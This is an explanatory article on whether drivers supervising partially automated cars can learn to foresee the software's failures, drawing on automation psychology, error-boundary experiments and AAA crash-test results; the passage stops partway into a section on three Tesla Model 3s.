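# Can Drivers Learn to Anticipate the Failures of Self-Driving Software?

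## What a supervising driver is asked to do

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for safety. Carmakers sell it under names such as Super Cruise, BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver has to watch for the car's mistakes and step in when it makes one. Psychologists, engineers and crash investigators have gathered evidence on whether ordinary drivers can learn to anticipate these mistakes, and on what they would need to know to do so.

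### The levels and who is responsible

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, in a document known as J3016.

| Level | Name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Steps in when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
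| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 | High automation | System, within set limits | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE marked it in 2021 by naming Levels 1 and 2 "Driver Support Systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "Automated Driving Systems", according to Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation*. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may stop watching, and the car issues a takeover request when the driver has to resume control. At Level 2, partial automation, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association.

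These levels define the driver's role, regardless of how the driver behaves. A driver who stops watching the road under a Level 1 cruise control "still has the role of driver", according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the standard that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE's early summary sheet, *automated driving*, describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", but the law tends to treat the driver's role similarly. It assumes a driver who can control the car at all times, even when the system malfunctions. The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* started from doubts that drivers can do this. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blame these drivers even for crashes that they could not reasonably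 avoid.

Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. The domain can be limited to motorway traffic jams.

In Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm reproduces SAE's list of the driver's duties. They include supervising the system, intervening when safety requires it, taking over all of the driving immediately when necessary, and deciding when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off. This last duty requires some foresight, because a driver can't make that decision for a stretch of road without some idea of how the system will cope there.

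### Supervised systems in late 2026

Tesla sells the best-known system. In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and costs $99 a month. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. In Europe, Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, because the system does not take over the full driving task and the driver must always pay attention. Tesla lists eight EU countries for it. The company now aims to offer unsupervised driving to customers in the second quarter of 2027, and only in cars that owners add to its small robotaxi fleet, according to Lambert (2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

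General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but not their eyes off the road, on specified highways. That restriction settles part of the decision about where to use the system. Tesla's system engages almost anywhere, so the driver has to make the whole decision, which includes foreseeing where the software might fail.

Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, but withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of an upcoming Level 2 system that does more. Other makers are also turning to supervised systems. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, the roboticists Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) expected Rivian, and Mercedes with the chipmaker Nvidia, to release supervised systems for city streets that year. In such a car, the driver sets a destination and the software may drive the whole way.

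Tesla claims its system is seven times safer than the average American driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that this average includes many older cars without modern safety equipment, and that the advantage shrinks to 1.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas driven by hand. Neither number corrects for where and when people choose to use the system. Both also measure the software together with its human supervisor, so they cannot show how safe the software would be alone.

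### How the software drives

Driving software used to be a chain of separate programs, and much of it still is. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to pick out vehicles, people and lanes and estimate how fast things are moving. Prediction software forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can test and repair each program separately, but they cannot write rules for every rare situation because traffic keeps producing new ones.

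An end-to-end system combines the separate stages of driving software into one neural network, which takes in camera images and other data and outputs driving actions. Engineers train the whole network together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every part of it. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. The network first learns to copy recorded human driving. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train it on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated, rewarding wide safety margins, smooth driving and fewer human interventions. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

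The label "end-to-end" is loose. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), these systems have internal structure, but they count as end-to-end because their designers train the parts with the final driving behaviour as the goal.

In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) described a drawback of learned systems for the supervising driver. Because car automation runs on trained networks and not on simple rules, they wrote, the only way to know what the car will do in a given situation is to try it. Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego had previously studied how airline pilots coped with cockpit automation.

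Nvidia and Mercedes try to limit the damage from the network's errors by running a conventional rule-based system beside it. A monitor switches to the rules when confidence in the network drops. This should help when the network's confidence is a good guide to its errors, but its confidence may not drop when it has missed an obstacle altogether.

### Foreseeing, noticing and acting

Supervision is better treated as three tasks than as one, because a driver can manage one of them and fail at the next.

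Suppose a driver is following another car with the automation on. The car ahead swerves into the next lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. Engineers call this a cut-out. Casner and Hutchins explain that it is hard for the software because adaptive cruise control has been tracking the car in front, and when that car moves aside, the system needs time to establish whether there is another one beyond it. They thought the automation was unlikely to handle this situation. Three years later Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, still counted cut-outs among the situations that challenged systems on the market. Newer software may well do better, but a driver still cannot be sure that it will brake in a particular case.

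Foreseeing a failure means expecting it before it begins, though it may never happen. For example, the driver notices that the van in front blocks the view, or that traffic further ahead has bunched up. The driver remembers that the system copes badly with obstacles revealed when the vehicle ahead swerves, and so widens the gap or takes over.

Noticing comes later, when the stopped vehicle is in plain view and the car is not slowing down. Seeing the vehicle is easy, but the driver also has to recognize that the car should have started braking by now and conclude that it is not going to.

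Then the driver has to act. Pipkorn divides this into two phases. In the preparation phase, the driver puts their hands back on the wheel and looks back at the road. In the intervention phase, they brake or steer and stabilize the car.

A supervising driver may have less than two seconds to react when the car ahead swerves around a stopped vehicle. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 mph, about 27 metres a second, with a two-second gap. If the car ahead swerves 1.5 seconds before reaching the stopped vehicle, the driver behind is 3.5 seconds, or 94 metres, away from it. Hard braking on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared) takes about 51 metres, which leaves 43 metres, or roughly 1.6 seconds, to notice the vehicle, understand the danger and reach the pedal. A driver who had foreseen the danger and kept a three-second gap would have 2.6 seconds.

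The design researcher Don Norman, who co-wrote an earlier paper with Casner and Hutchins, thinks people need far more time. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) estimates that a driver takes ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening. A car at 60 mph covers about 900 feet in ten seconds. This estimate looks too pessimistic for a driver who is already watching the road, because most drivers coped when experimenters staged the cut-out in real cars.

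In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for half an hour, after which the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers' interpretation was that these drivers didn't understand that they had to act. Pipkorn analyzed the same event and found that some drivers hit the object without having put their hands on the wheel. The test used a real vehicle, which makes it better evidence than most simulator work. But each driver met the event only once, after thirty minutes in which the automation had made no mistakes, so the test shows how unprepared drivers respond but doesn't measure how much they could learn.

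Drivers also seem to anticipate hazards less well under partial automation. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most people responded to hazards proactively when they drove the car themselves. With partial automation, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, with less time left before a collision.

### Failures with and without a warning

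A takeover request relieves the driver of most of the foreseeing and noticing, because the car sounds an alert and the driver has only to respond. But this works only if the system detects its own difficulty early enough. Under the United Nations rules for conditional automation that Pipkorn describes, a car whose driver does not respond must begin to bring itself to a safe stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. As Pipkorn notes, this assumes that the car can detect trouble more than ten seconds ahead. In a cut-out, the car in front hides the stopped vehicle until the last moment, so a request would come too late to help. A car that lets its driver read must therefore deal with the stopped vehicle by itself.

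A silent failure is one that the system does not detect and so gives no warning of. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Awareness to Intent* that the system keeps driving while its internal picture no longer matches the road. For example, it may have failed to perceive a stopped vehicle, or it may have planned a path straight into one. The two failures look the same from the driver's seat.

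Pipkorn uses the term more narrowly, for a failure in a situation the system was designed to handle, and calls an obstacle beyond the system's abilities a "system limitation". The driver gets no warning in either case, but the distinction matters for teaching foresight because a manual can list known limitations but not failures the makers did not expect.

Partially automated cars also issue takeover requests, but Wang and colleagues think that silent failures, in which nothing prompts the driver to act, are probably more common at Level 2. This is a judgement rather than a count. The firmer reason to worry about silent failures is that the driver may be the only safeguard at Level 2, whereas at Level 3 the makers undertake to catch the system's difficulties.

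Pipkorn's experiments suggest that a warning helps. When a simulated automated system issued a takeover request before the same cut-out, no driver crashed. The alert alone does not fully explain this result, since these drivers were back in manual control, and knew it, by the time the obstacle appeared.

### What does the driver have to know?

A supervising driver needs what psychologists call a mental model, a working idea of what a system does, when it works and when it fails. One driver may believe that the car brakes for anything in its path. Another may believe that it follows the vehicle in front and needs a moment to find the next one. Only the second driver has a reason to be wary behind a van. A mental model can go out of date overnight if a software update changes how the car behaves.

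Situation awareness concerns the present moment. In the usual account, which goes back to the psychologist Mica Endsley, it has three levels: noticing what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A supervising driver has to foresee both what the traffic will do and how the car will respond. The drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle probably predicted the traffic correctly but misjudged how the car would respond.

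How much a driver needs to know to do this is disputed. Casner and Hutchins drew up a minimum list for driver training that covers what each function does, which sensors it depends on, how human attention fades, and that the driver remains in charge. Nothing on it requires an understanding of neural networks. They also want drivers to learn that each function has situations in which it will not work, some of them "unknown even to the engineers who designed the system". If so, no course can give drivers a complete list of failures. Without one, what must a driver know to foresee a failure, or at least to notice it and act in time?

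## Does supervision require understanding the algorithm?

It is plausible that drivers must know how the software works to supervise it. A driver who knows that adaptive cruise control needs time to find the next vehicle can work out that a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane, is dangerous without having experienced one. The case for this view comes mostly from factories and airliners, where people supervised automation decades before drivers did.

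### Checking a machine that decides faster than its supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what work remains for people once engineers have automated an industrial plant. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working properly.

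Bainbridge argued that a person who monitors an automatic system "has been given an impossible task". Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator. If they can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator's judgement of what is acceptable can't be trusted much either.

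If a person has to check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Makers of end-to-end driving systems have instead given up rules that an engineer could read, in the hope of better driving.

The operator of a chemical process may need special training or a special display just to know what the process should be doing at a given moment, but a licensed driver already knows what good driving looks like and can see through the windscreen that the car should be slowing down. A driver can therefore usually judge whether the software's decisions are acceptable. However, this judgement comes late, because it relies on what the car has already done or failed to do. In the cut-out described earlier, it leaves the driver less than two seconds to react. To foresee the failure, the driver has to predict the decision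 before the car makes it, and knowledge of the software might help with that.

Bainbridge was cautious about how much theoretical knowledge could help operators. Operators acquire useful knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing the results. If they learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises, they probably won't understand much of it and won't remember it. Training also can't cover every fault, since "no one can be taught about unknown properties of the system". People can only practise solving problems with the information they have. This limit already applied to control systems that engineers had designed by hand.

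Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses air and the car begins to pull to one side, a driver with both hands on the wheel will feel it, but automatic steering will correct for the pull until it no longer can. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

### Surprises in the cockpit

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines simulator studies, pilot surveys, and incident and accident reports to describe what happens when airline crews mispredict the automation they supervise. In an automation surprise, the autoflight system does something the crew did not expect, or doesn't do something they did expect. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

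The surprise comes at the end of a longer process. It may begin when a pilot enters an instruction while the system is in the wrong mode, or when the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic and what its sensors detect. The crew then misunderstands what the automation will do, but nothing looks wrong. Some time later the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or climbs through its target altitude without levelling off. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, and sometimes had too little time left to recover. Most of these episodes had no serious consequences, largely because skilled crews caught them, but a few contributed to accidents.

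According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A partially automated car acts without instruction nearly all the time. Designers can improve the feedback, but teaching drivers can help only with the gaps in their mental model.

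Casner and Hutchins, looking back on research on pilots and automation, found it ironic that predicting the automation seemed to require more knowledge of how it worked than researchers had expected. This is probably the best evidence that supervisors need to understand the algorithm. But much of what confused pilots was mode logic, which engineers had written down and could explain. Researchers turned it into simplified models that pilots could learn without studying the millions of lines of code underneath.

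Cars have mode logic too. In the owner's manuals that Casner and Hutchins read, most functions could be engaged, armed (ready for use) or off. Adaptive cruise control might engage only above one speed and drop out below another. A function could switch itself off, or pass control to a second function that did only part of the same job, with little indication to the driver. A driver who learns these rules will correctly predict what the car does whenever the rules apply. Casner and Hutchins expected drivers to forget the details, so they put more emphasis on teaching drivers to check the display that shows which functions are active.

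### What changes with a trained network

Casner and Hutchins draw the lesson from aviation that people must know how an automated system works to predict what it will do. But they also think that people can only learn what a trained network will do by trying it, so knowing how it works is no longer enough. These claims are in tension, and together they seem to leave drivers unable to predict what the software will do.

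Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains why knowing how the software works helps drivers so little. Machine learning leaves no distinct rules to inspect, and even the developers often don't know which features of a situation the system relies on or where its limits lie. For example, a network that brakes for stopped lorries might be responding to their outline, their rear lights or the dark area underneath them. Each would lead to different failures, and an engineer couldn't tell from a diagram of the network which one it was using. A driver who had studied neural networks would know that errors are more likely in situations unlike the training data, but couldn't say which situations those were without knowing what was in the data.

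Users therefore have to build their mental models from experience, and Endsley reports that these models are often wrong. Research on explainable AI has found that people readily adopt very inaccurate ideas of how AI systems work and then keep them. A software update may also change the system while the user is still learning it.

Knowing where a system is likely to have difficulties matters because people can often compensate for its unreliability by paying more attention there. A driver who knows that the car struggles at roadworks can concentrate there and relax a little elsewhere. Without that knowledge, the driver has to be equally attentive everywhere, which people do badly. Endsley adds that people are poor judges of their own situation awareness, so they may not notice when they need to pay more attention.

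Endsley's paper is a review with no new experiments. One of its five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, is based on the systems of early 2023 and has dated quickly. Its argument about opacity has held up much better, because a network that drives more skilfully is no easier to understand.

Endsley thinks explanations have helped developers more than users so far, and that people making decisions in real time can't stop to study them. Norman notes that even airline pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, though at cruising altitude, five or six miles up, they have that time. A driver can't work out the software's likely error from its design while the error is happening. Understanding the software can help only if the driver has already learned from it what to expect by the time the van ahead starts to swerve.

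If designers don't know some of the software's limits, knowing the algorithm can't be enough to foresee every failure, though it may help with some. Whether a driver needs to know the algorithm at all is a separate question.

### The case for knowing less

People supervise many things whose inner workings they don't understand, because knowing how something behaves can be enough to act on. A driving instructor can often tell that a learner is about to brake too late for a roundabout without knowing anything about the learner's nervous system. A rider may know that a horse shies at flapping plastic without understanding how horses see.

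Woods and Sarter heard something similar from airline training managers. In their paraphrase, pilots had to know how the system works, "but especially how to work the system in different situations". They also heard that the most important thing to learn is when to switch it off.

During their jet training, Casner and Hutchins had to draw aircraft systems from memory, with every significant component, and they often couldn't see the point. The industry eventually adopted the idea of "actionable" system knowledge, which helps a person make sense of behaviour they have not seen before and choose what to do next. In Casner and Hutchins's examples for cars, adaptive cruise control may depend on a single radar sensor in the grille, which driving through a muddy puddle can disable. A mattress on the roof can block the lane-keeping camera, and a child's sticker on the rear bumper can obscure a radar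 there.

These facts are about the mechanism, so actionable knowledge can include how the car works. Each takes one sentence to teach, and a driver who knows it will act differently, for example by wiping the sensor or leaving the cruise control off. The number of layers in the neural network is not actionable, because knowing it would not change what any driver does.

The comparison with a driving instructor is imperfect because instructors were once learners themselves, and human mistakes follow a familiar pattern. Someone who has just managed a busy junction will rarely drive into a lorry parked in plain view, but software might, because what is hard for a network may not look hard to a person. An instructor's sense of what is difficult could therefore mislead someone supervising a self-driving car. The driver is more like a horse rider, since horses also take fright at things that people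 find harmless. But a nervous horse shies often, so its rider has plenty of chances to learn why.

### Four kinds of understanding

Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means, because a driver could understand at least four different things about a partially automated car. The table lists them, with invented figures.

| What the driver understands | Example | What it lets the driver predict |
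|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Cruise control follows the vehicle ahead and needs a moment to find the next one | Failures that follow from the design, including ones the driver has never met |
| The error boundary | The car does not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling above 50 mph | Whether the car will cope with the situation ahead |
| Reliability by type of situation | The car needs help at about one roundabout in fifty | How likely trouble is, and so where to be most alert |
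| The driver's own role | If the car does not brake, nobody else will | What will follow if the driver does nothing |

Understanding the mechanism helps because one fact can explain several situations. The way cruise control tracks the vehicle ahead explains both the cut-out and a problem that Casner and Hutchins describe on curves, where the system may suddenly start tracking a car in the next lane. Drivers can make such inferences when engineers have built the behaviour in as an identifiable function, but an end-to-end network gives them much less to reason from.

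*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes how a system works from when it errs, which is its error boundary. A driver can know one without the other. After a car has missed the same faded exit line five times, its driver knows part of the error boundary but may have no idea of the cause. An engineer who helped design the network may know nothing about that exit.

Knowledge of reliability by type of situation is less precise, because it gives the driver only the probability of a failure, but it can still be useful. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, including its common failures. In three experiments, these descriptions could improve how well people and AI performed together. How much they helped depended on how obvious the failures already were to people,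 and on whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong. Drivers can usually correct the car if they have enough time. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a driver's stated trust may be a poor sign of whether such information has worked.

The driver's own role is the easiest of these to teach, and no software update changes it. It includes choosing when to use the automation, which Casner and Hutchins want drivers to decide before setting off. They give drowsiness as an example of a bad time to use it, because automation reduces a tired driver's attention further, even though letting the car drive seems sensible. A driver can follow that advice without knowing anything about the software.

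Still, drivers can know their role without knowing when to act. A driver may accept responsibility for the car and yet expect it to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. Knowing something about where the car fails would help, and how easily drivers can learn this depends on the pattern of its failures.

### What makes an error boundary learnable

Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function that labels each input "true" if the system handles it correctly and "false" if it doesn't. The user's mental model is a second such function, which labels each input by whether the user trusts the system on it, based only on features the user can see. Where the two functions differ, the user either trusts the system when it is wrong, which is dangerous, or overrides it when it is right, which wastes effort.

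They expected three properties to affect learning. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it. "Fails at night in rain" is more parsimonious than "fails at night in rain, or by day in low sun". A boundary is stochastic, or partly random, if the description doesn't cleanly separate failures from successes, as when the car fails on only some rainy nights. The third property is the number of visible features, since each additional feature multiplies the possible explanations for a failure.

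To test this, Bansal and colleagues had people play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed by, and the player had to decide whether each was defective. The player could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin, or press a "compute" button to get the right answer without earning anything. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't rely on their own expertise and had to learn when Marvin was wrong in order to score well.

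The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They then removed the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not really trying. This may also have excluded some who tried and failed to learn, so the results could somewhat overstate how well people learned.

On average, players got closer to the best possible score as the game went on. One player's record shows how. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, so its errors depended on two of the three visible features, size and shape, but not on colour. After an expensive mistake, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept trusting it on small blue ones and lost money on those. The player then learned to override on small blue circles, slipped up once more on a red one, and finally worked out that colour was irrelevant.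 Most of the wrong decisions came before about round 45, but the player chose correctly every time only after finding the full rule.

Players scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two separate patterns, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed one. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But for a given number of features, players did better when a single pattern had more conditions, because this confined the errors to a narrower set of objects.

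Randomness had the largest effect, though not in every form. When Marvin made mistakes only on objects that matched the pattern, whether on 100%, 85% or 70% of them, the share of players choosing the best action rose over time and eventually reached 100%. Less consistent errors did make it harder to learn when to trust Marvin. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that matched the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share hardly rose, staying close to 50%.

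Weak incentives may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right on 85% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its advice on them earns an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never errs there. A player who always pressed "compute" would have lost very little. But errors on both sides of a boundary are also confusing, because when Marvin is wrong about a large blue square, the player can't tell whether the error reflects a new pattern or chance.

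A driver is probably in this last situation more often than the software's behaviour would suggest. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random simply because the person and the machine use different features. Two junctions that look identical to a driver may differ, for the network, in the contrast of a kerb or the angle of a reflection. The car's failures may then follow a consistent pattern that the driver cannot see. Individual cars may also differ.

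Learning should also be harder on the road for other reasons. The players got feedback after every choice and saw enough errors within one session to find the pattern. A driver who brakes early for a stopped lorry never finds out whether the car would have braked by itself, so careful supervision makes driving safer but gives the driver less evidence about when the car fails. A traffic scene also has far more than three features.

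The game is very different from driving, and its exact figures don't carry over. But it shows that one system can be easier to supervise than another with the same accuracy. There is little other evidence on this point. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) reported little prior research comparing different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break expectations

Even if a driver learns the boundary, a software update may change it. Bansal and colleagues summarize separate experiments in which they found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of human and AI perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of that work, explains that users learn over many interactions where they can trust a system, and an update may introduce errors in those places.

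Suppose a driver regularly meets 100 types of situation, and the car fails in 10 of them. The driver knows all 10 and takes over each time, so no failure goes uncorrected. An update then cuts the number of failing types to 5, but 2 of these are new. The car now fails in fewer types of situation, but the driver still guards against the old 10 and is unprepared for the 2 new ones.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 88 out of 90, or about 98%. All of the new danger lies in the remaining 2%. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalize new errors of this kind during training, even if this makes the new version somewhat less accurate. Carmakers could also do something simpler and tell drivers what has got worse. With a trained network, they would have to find this out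 by testing the new version on everything the old one could do.

### How long it takes to learn from rare failures

Even if the software never changed, a driver might not encounter enough failures to learn from them. Suppose one type of failure occurs at random, once per 20,000 miles on average, and a driver covers 12,000 miles a year with the system on. The driver would average 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6 encounters a year. The chance of meeting none in a year is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, and the chance of meeting two or more is about 12%. Even five encounters, a small sample by the standards of the assembly-line game, would take an average of 5 / 0.6 years, or a little over eight.

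The same sums for other invented rates show how quickly learning from experience breaks down.

| One failure per | Expected encounters a year | Chance of none in a year | Average time to five encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 60 | Practically zero | 1 month |
| 2,000 miles | 6 | 0.2% | 10 months |
| 20,000 miles | 0.6 | 55% | 8 years |
| 200,000 miles | 0.06 | 94% | 83 years |

A driver will soon get to know a failure that happens every 200 miles. If a failure happens once every 20,000 miles, the car will have received many updates before the driver sees it a fifth time, and the driver may well have replaced the car by then. This assumes that the system is on for every mile. If the driver uses it for only half of them, seeing the rarer failure five times takes nearly 17 years.

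Real failures are spread unevenly. If a badly marked junction causes one, the people who commute through it may encounter the failure every month, while other drivers never do. This helps the commuters, but it means a driver's experience may be of little use on an unfamiliar road.

Drivers learn less from uneventful driving than it seems. Under the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If a car has handled the same junction perfectly 300 times, which takes over a year at one pass per working day, that limit is 3/300, or 1%, though most people would by then have concluded that the car can handle the junction. A car that fails there once in a hundred passes would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Over the next 300 passes, the same car would have about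 a 95% chance of failing at least once.

Better software makes this problem worse for the supervisor, even apart from the loss of attention as failures become rarer. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training that person.

Carmakers are in a much better position to learn. If a million people drove the imaginary car, together they would encounter the one-in-20,000-mile failure 600,000 times a year. A maker that recorded and sorted these events could describe a good part of the error boundary, even if none of its engineers could explain it. A single driver would have to get this information from the maker or someone else who had pooled many drivers' experience.

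Drivers can also learn more from their own experience by sorting failures into broader categories. Suppose ten failures, each occurring once per 20,000 miles, all involve something hidden behind the vehicle ahead. A driver who treats them as separate problems will meet each one about every 20 months, while a driver who groups them as "the car is bad at things it couldn't see coming" will meet six examples a year. The broad category is less accurate, so the second driver will often slow down or take over behind a van when the car would have coped. But the rule is short enough to remember and may also cover failures that nobody has recorded yet.

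## Tests of how predictable the failures are

A rule such as "the car is bad at things it couldn't see coming" helps a driver only if real cars fail in fairly regular ways. A driver might know that a system handles merging traffic badly and still not know whether it will brake for the van now moving into the lane. Tests of production cars suggest that drivers can often foresee the kind of failure, but much less often a particular instance of it.

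### What goes wrong on the motorway

In October 2024, staff of the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove five new cars on congested Los Angeles motorways to test their partial automation. They rotated through the cars so that a nervous driver would not skew the results for any one car. They pressed a button whenever they had to take over or the system behaved abnormally. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) lists 533 such events in 1,708 miles, or one every 3.2 miles. The drivers intervened in 451 of them.

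Three of the cars, from Honda, Mazda and Volkswagen, required the driver's hands on the wheel. The other two, a Ford and a Lexus, allowed hands-off driving on highways their makers had mapped.

| What went wrong | Hands-on cars (1,020 miles) | Hands-off cars (689 miles) | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in | 153 | 46 | 37% |
| Poor lane centring | 121 | 30 | 28% |
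| No restart after a stop | 70 | 1 | 13% |
| Steering or cruise control switched itself off | 47 | 10 | 11% |
| Too little braking for traffic ahead | 37 | 6 | 8% |
| Other | 9 | 3 | 2% |

Five kinds of event make up 98% of the total. A driver could learn that list in a minute, and a commuter in this sort of traffic would soon learn it from experience. At the rate AAA recorded, someone driving 29 miles a day, the American average, would see the system mishandle about three cut-ins daily. Many of the events were mild, though. The lane-centring problems ranged from driving slightly off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles.

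The counts don't show how often the systems handled the same situations correctly. AAA's drivers could mark an especially good response, but they did not log every cut-in. A driver should brake at every cut-in if the cars mishandled nine out of ten, but can only be wary if they mishandled one in ten.

The failures a driver should expect also depend on the traffic. In AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), drivers covered about 4,000 miles of public highway in five earlier cars and noted 521 events, roughly one every eight miles. Lane-keeping problems accounted for 73% of them, compared with 28% in the Los Angeles traffic. The cars and roads differed, so this doesn't show that lane keeping improved. But a driver who had learned which failures were common in the 2020 test would not have expected cut-ins to be the main problem in a traffic jam.

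The hands-off cars had far fewer events, one every 7.2 miles compared with one every 2.3 miles for the other cars. They also issued 126 requests for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel, one every 5.5 miles, usually without an explanation. AAA noticed that these requests often came where lane markings were worn or on curves taken at speed, so a driver could learn to expect many of them. Silent or nearly silent deactivations are more troublesome. AAA found that drivers could miss the icons and sounds that announced them, particularly when they were watching the road.

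Tesla's system drives on city streets too, and its failures are rarer. According to InsideEVs, the firm AMCI Testing drove a Model 3 for more than 1,000 miles on two early releases of the end-to-end software, versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. The car drove flawlessly most of the time but occasionally made mistakes that could be dangerous. In newer driving, Tesla's engineers covered over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's page on its supervised system. A low collision rate is good for drivers, but they can't tell from it where the remaining failures are.

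### The same obstacle, nine times

AAA's engineers parked a soft dummy car halfway into the lane on a closed track. They drove three production cars towards it three times each, at about 30 mph with the automation on. The driver did nothing to prevent a collision.

| Car | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW X7 | Hit at 28.9 mph | Hit at 25.1 mph | Stopped 4.7 feet short |
| Kia Telluride | Hit at 23.1 mph | Hit at 27.3 mph | Hit at 28.6 mph |
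| Subaru Outback | Stopped 2.6 feet short | Stopped 2.1 feet short | Hit at 14.4 mph |

BMW's owner's manual warned that the car does not detect a vehicle ahead until that vehicle is completely within the lane, and Subaru's listed stopped vehicles among the things its cameras may have difficulty detecting. A driver who had read and remembered these warnings could have foreseen the danger, but nobody could have foreseen that the BMW would hit the obstacle twice and then stop short of it.

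AAA also had the three cars follow a moving vehicle that braked to a stop at up to 0.6 g, which is hard braking. They did not hit it in any of the 27 runs. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, but that is far below the rate for a vehicle parked half in the lane, which the cars hit in six of nine runs.

The assembly-line game showed that people can learn a pattern like this even when the system fails only some of the time. But drivers may stop learning too early. A Subaru owner who has seen the car brake for a parked vehicle twice might reasonably conclude that it always does. But even a car that hits the obstacle half the time has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding it three times in a row.

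General ratings don't help much in finding these weak spots. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested five cars from model years 2016 to 2018, all with automatic emergency braking it had rated superior. When its engineers drove them at 31 mph toward a stationary target with only that braking switched on, the two Teslas hit it and the other three cars did not.

### Three cars of the same model

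*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) found large differences between cars of the same model, so what an owner learns about one car may not hold for another. Bauchwitz and Cummings, then at Duke University, rented three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service in North Carolina, and the same person drove all three through four tests.

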